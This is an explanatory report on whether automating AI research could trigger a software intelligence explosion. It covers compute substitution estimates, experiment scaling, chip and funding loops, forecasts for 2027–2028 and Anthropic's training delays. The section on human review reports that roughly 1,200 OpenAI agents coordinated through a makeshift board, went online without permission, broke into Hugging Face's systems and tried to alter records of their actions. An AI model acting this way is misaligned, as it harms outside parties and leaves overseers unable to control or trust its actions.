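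On these grounds, Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. The two ends of that range give similar results for ten times the labour, but differ by a factor of three for a thousand times. The lower end also depends on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a cap below about 30 is implausible. The note gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

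### Why Whitfill and Wu get two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the way companies respond to this shows how easily one can replace the other. The basic equation is

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They give a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

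They then assumed that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its frontier models. This number is proportional to

research compute / training compute

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

An invented example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of computing power halves while salaries stay the same, and a company responds by buying six times as much compute per researcher. It now spends three times as much on compute per researcher, so it seems to be shifting toward the cheaper input. But suppose its frontier models also need ten times as much compute to train. A frontier-scale experiment now costs five times as much, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher. It is spending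 more on experiments even though each one has become more expensive, as people do with things they can't easily replace.

With exponents of one half and a fixed number of experiments, research grows only with the square root of software quality, so r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, which is higher than any of the central estimates. But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This holds only if the experiments don't have to keep up with the frontier, because more efficient methods improve the frontier model too.

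The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, so the finding that companies can't replace these experiments follows partly from the assumption. You's estimate for the same company and year gives a very different ratio, with nine times as much compute going to experiments as to final training.

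Forethought has another objection to the second version. For the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues give current growth rates of 4- to 5-fold a year for training compute and about 3.3-fold for chips, so the number of frontier-size runs the chips could support falls by roughly a quarter each year. If such runs were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is a good argument against perfect complements but a weaker one against partial complements, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra staff may have made up for the drop in possible runs.

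### Do small experiments work for large models?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop. Half could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the methods that took significant resources, requirements doubled each year. Training compute grew much faster, so experiments don't seem to have needed to keep pace with frontier models.

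A count of methods, however, gives a trivial one the same weight as a major one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which attributes most past efficiency gains to methods that help more at larger scale, measures gains by size and gets a different result. Two changes account for 88 percent of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

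Small experiments can reveal methods that help most at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Someone who plotted those results could have guessed that the gap would keep growing.

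Small experiments can mislead developers about larger models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used experiments on fairly small models to work out a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text. The rule worked well at those sizes but recommended too little text for larger models. Developers who followed it would have wasted more and more computing power until DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. Better experiments at the same small scale might have avoided some of the error, because part of it came from how the researchers counted parameters and set up training.

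In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson considers this question central to the debate about a software explosion. The evidence so far suggests that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress without ending it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the biggest gains come from methods that depend on large amounts of computing power, but that researchers could keep discovering methods that don't, even if the supply froze. It predicts that automated search will be especially good at finding these, because each test needs little computing power.

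However, small improvements may add up to less than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had multiplied. Thousands of agents that each test one change on a small model could therefore report much more progress than the final model shows.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way that gains from experiments needing little computing power could run out. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the one that is easy to test. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Growth would speed up only temporarily unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Forethought is more optimistic, because it expects AI to find at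 least one route to better systems that doesn't need experiments requiring a lot of computing power.

A company could measure all this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes. That would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

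### Three-month training runs

If every generation of AI had to finish a training run of three months or more before it could help with the next, there could be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast if each one were a large improvement. Four generations, each about 3.2 times as good as the one before, would produce a hundredfold gain in a year.

Eth and Davidson suggest that efficiency gains could make training runs shorter. Suppose researchers find methods that need a quarter of the computing power. The developer could keep the three-month run and quadruple the model's effective compute, or train a model no better than the last in about three weeks. It could also split the gain by doubling effective compute in a six-week run. Shorter runs therefore mean smaller improvements, unless efficiency is rising very quickly.

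Developers can also get around the delay by continuing to improve the same model after pretraining, as they already do. But Cursor's five-hourly updates brought only small gains and needed a strong model to start from. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an explosion or how much either workaround can help.

Experiments take time too, even when chips are plentiful. A training run has many steps, and each needs the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can do that.

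The same applies to the researchers. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and put the pieces together. The tools for this, such as software that coordinates a team of agents, improve over time. In Trammell's model, their rate of improvement determines what happens after full automation:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research grows, the usual estimates of r still apply.
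- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how fast the tools improve. One way to find out would be to have increasingly large groups of agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun and see when extra agents stop helping.

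### People who check the work

Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and by Amdahl's law it would limit the whole process however fast AI did the rest. Having AI do the checking has only partly solved this so far. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents. Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem, and say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

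Human review limits the loop only as long as companies or the law require it. A company can't ignore a shortage of chips, but it can choose to review less. Competition may push it to do so, and the harm may not show up at once. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 internal agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

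### Better chips and more chips

So far we have assumed that the stock of chips is fixed, but AI can also help increase it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines used in chip factories. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, mine the materials and make the chips.

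| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 1 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 1 million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

These numbers are very rough, and the percentages ignore obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Software comes first because the work is entirely digital and developers can automate their own jobs most easily. Chip research is harder to automate because it needs physical experiments and much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice. Production comes last because it needs capable robots, and AI has improved relatively slowly in robotics.

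Each type of explosion adds a loop to the one before:

- A software explosion needs only the software loop.
- An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology. Forethought puts the chance that these two loops together would accelerate at 75 percent.
- A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, and has a 90 percent chance of accelerating.

The slowest loops are also the most likely to accelerate. Hardware research has historically given better returns than software research. Each doubling of research on computer hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, whereas most estimates for AI software are between one and two. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to obtain.

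A company can avoid some of the delay by designing chips that existing factories can make. AI helps with design, as AlphaEvolve does at Google, but manufacturing still takes months. The proposed way to speed up chip production is to have robots build factories more quickly, but there is little sign of that yet.

These loops could also restart a software explosion that had slowed for lack of computing power. Forethought finds it plausible that software would improve very quickly by a factor of about 1,000, slow down, and then speed up again years later as AI led to more and better chips.

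*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the combination. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single field could produce explosive growth alone.

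In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research, and growth reaches infinity within six years even though AI automates only 5 percent of the work in other fields. But they call the simulation simple, and Ord's objection to models that reach infinity is especially strong here, because the time each round takes can't shrink toward zero while new chip factories take years to build.

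### Who pays for the chips?

The money loop is already running. Better models bring in money from customers and investors, developers spend it on chips, and the chips help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI developers' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, except at Anthropic. But investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the developers' spending. The loop therefore depends on how much people expect AI to earn, and it could weaken suddenly if those expectations fell.

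Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, money could make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the software loop to sustain itself. Since the arrival of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 percent, or 0.6 of what is needed. In their model the strengths of the loops add up, and the total has to be above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that money for training compute and data adds 0.25, and money for experiments and AI researchers adds 0.2:

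0.6 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.05

Progress would then sustain its own acceleration, but only as fast as companies could raise money and install chips. The 9 percent figure is a very rough estimate and has been rising, so the software loop may need less help in future.

A single company can easily turn revenue into chips as long as its orders don't affect the price. But when every developer expands at once, the supply of chips and electricity limits them all. Chip supply has kept up well so far, growing 3.3-fold a year, which doubles the total every seven months. Forethought's figures suggest that the Earth has enough energy for about 100,000 times as much chip production, so the more immediate limit on electricity is how quickly companies can build power plants and connect data centres to them.

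Money may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are already investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and that figure has been quadrupling annually. Three more years at that rate would bring this one company's spending to $2.6 trillion a year, or roughly 8 percent of current US GDP. AI would have to earn far more than it does now to support such spending, so growth in computing power will probably slow within a few years unless AI also speeds up the wider economy.

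## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Several forecasters now think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, while others expect this to take years longer or think progress will level off first. Most of the early forecasts rely on METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Few doubters deny that AI helps with research, but they question how much it helps, whether the help will keep growing, and whether success in AI research would carry over to other work.

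### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the first would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that the second would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

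They used several methods:

| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent rate of improvement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how far Claude has taken over each kind of research task | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point | How much more each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
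| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks because these methods draw heavily on METR's study or on figures from Anthropic, and an error in either source would move several dates at once. The earliest date has the weakest support. In August, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Filtering keeps only the rare simulations that reach that speed-up. If the model failed to predict it because it leaves something out, those simulations may be a poor guide to 2027. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

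On 6 November, Cotra published a simpler extrapolation, in which a naive projection of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of research compounds. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection relies on this year's jump in the ratings, part of which may come from where Anthropic set the cutoff for "leading" a task.

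Chan and colleagues more modestly forecast that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which have recently doubled about every three months, and call the result tentative. An AI system that can finish such a project might still need people to decide which projects to start.

Other forecasts from November are more spread out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli thinks it is unlikely in 2027 and believes people are revising their forecasts too quickly.

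Anthropic has described three possible futures without giving dates. In the first, the trend stalls and today's AI abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely, the second is probably where things are heading, and the third is plausible.

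### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low but may turn out to have been nearly right.

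He has conceded a clearer mistake. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon now seems to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate its own development by 2027. That was the forecasters' most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind the scenario, though those early predictions were the easiest to verify. The AI Futures Project's own, harsher grading put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and the speed-up from AI at only 17 percent of the predicted level. Lifland and colleagues now calculate from METR's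 result that the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. A swing that large probably reflects the difficulty of measuring the speed-up as much as the accuracy of the scenario.

The group's dates have also changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was that time horizons were growing faster than expected. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

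That kind of judgement is a weak point of the method, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how quickly the gain in speed doubles. To use invented numbers, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. The forecast moved because of METR's report in November, and the new method changed it very little.

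Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and that deadline is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that the forecast was unlikely to come true. That still looks right, since Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's own research in August.

### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the pace itself keeps rising. As an invented example, suppose progress starts the year at twice its old pace. If the pace holds steady, the year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles at the end of every eight months, the year brings 2.7 years' worth, and if it doubles at the end of every four months, 4.7. Mowshowitz likewise says that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

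So far, the public data show a faster pace at Anthropic but not one that keeps rising, because the company's capability scores have followed a roughly straight line since late 2025. That doesn't support the later dates, since the research taste method in the table assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. In the AI Futures Project's view, compounding mainly determines how quickly AI would go from being superhuman at research to being superhuman at everything.

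Tadepalli instead disputes the size of AI's contribution. He points to extra chips for experiments, and also works out what a large labour uplift would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. He doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, this implies that the newer models make each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

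These questions are much better than asking people to name a multiplier, because people have to choose between things a research team wants. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the survey leaves out whatever researchers had gained from AI up to that point. The survey also covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.12.

He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, even though its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If better internal models were the key to faster progress, a company that lacked them should have fallen further behind. But he acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a lead in models they haven't released, which is the best reply to this argument.

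There is some evidence of acceleration outside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining loss that shows "remarkable acceleration" over roughly the past year, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). This suggests that the speed-up isn't just a quirk of Anthropic's benchmark scores, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from AI systems doing research and how much from people or larger training runs.

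### Do checkable tasks represent research?

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

The second group's best argument is that the tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to define, delegate and check, so the rising share of automated work is not evidence that the remaining tasks will be automated too.

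Optimists reply that apparent obstacles have often turned out to be temporary. In 2025, for example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see a basic lack of general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect quick improvement. Because either side can explain away such evidence, workshop participants concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance. Almost everyone agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

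Evidence since then partly supports both groups. AI has become far better at checkable work than even Greenblatt expected, but the gap between its performance on checkable work and on other work has also widened. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half of its horizon on METR's tasks, and finds no sign that the gap between these two horizons is growing quickly.

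The forecast by Chan and colleagues shows how much these gaps matter. If AI can now complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and a three-month project takes 520 hours, the length of task it can complete must double 3.7 times to reach three-month projects. The table shows when that would happen, starting from late November 2026.

| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Early 2028 |
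| It doubles every 7 months, as it did before 2024 | Early 2029 |
| It doubles every 3.6 months, but is a third as long on real research | Mid-2028 |
| It doubles every 3.6 months, but is 133 times shorter on real research | Early 2030 |

Naam found the 133-fold gap for real tasks at OpenAI, using a stricter standard of 80 percent reliability. A return to the old pace would delay the milestone by a year, and a gap as large as Naam's would delay it by two years. If the horizon on real work also grows more slowly than the benchmark trend, as his data suggest, the milestone would come later than 2030.

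AI may find good research judgement harder to acquire than the ability to work for long periods. When Anthropic tested its models on 127 moments at which a researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The company responds that most progress doesn't depend on brilliant choices. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. They also warn that evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting a research agenda, might appear only shortly before full automation.

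### Could progress level off, or stay inside the laboratory?

Exponential growth can turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Anthropic gives two reasons why AI progress might flatten. The first is that larger models and more data may never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would require a new idea as important as the transformer. The second is that chips and electricity may run short. The second reason is more concrete, since spending on chips can't keep quadrupling for many more years.

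Anthropic replies that every ability it can measure has followed the same curve, and that it has not yet seen the curve bend. This is fair evidence against an imminent stall, but weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029, because an S-curve looks exponential until shortly before it flattens. An eventual chip shortage is a more serious problem for forecasts that AI research will be automated in the 2030s than for forecasts of 2027, which could still be right if AI takes over the research before chips run short.

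Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal technology", expect a slower course for a different reason. They think the pace of change depends mainly on how quickly people put AI to use, which is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool that hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, for example, missed many cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators, lawyers and cautious managers limit how fast such tools spread. They therefore expect even very capable AI to change the world over decades, giving people time to adapt.

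The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will probably enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn such calculations. The project also doubts that caution is as widespread as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. As a counterexample, it cites an untested update that a hugely influential website released two days before the project began writing the piece.

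Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different places. Slow adoption in hospitals does little to slow research at an AI company, where staff can start using a new model the day it is ready. Its effect on research would be more indirect, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips.

AI could also automate AI research and remain mediocre at much else. Tadepalli stresses that METR's result is evidence only about AI research. Many people with later forecasts doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. AI companies have plenty of data about their own work but little about, say, running a factory. Toner and colleagues say the outcome depends on how much AI can learn from a few examples and how often it has to wait for real experiments. The step might take months if AI learns quickly and can practise in simulations, but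 if each field needs its own data and years of trial and error, large effects elsewhere could come long after AI research is automated.

### Anthropic's brakes

All these forecasts could also be wrong because developers choose to slow down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI abilities should advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, his second essay announced a training delay at the company and called for AI guardrails (Lotz, 2026).

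Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve later models' abilities. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

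In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the delayed training run can use whatever they find. The company mostly loses the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. To take invented numbers, if the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days later would set research back by about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the real figure is slightly higher than the project's estimate.

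The 14-day wait should have a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

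Critics such as Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, consider 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can hurt a company in a close race but make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

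The estimate of two to three days also depends on the disputed assumption that research can advance quickly without new frontier-scale training runs. If researchers learn the most important things only from those runs, a six-week delay could set Anthropic back by much closer to six weeks.
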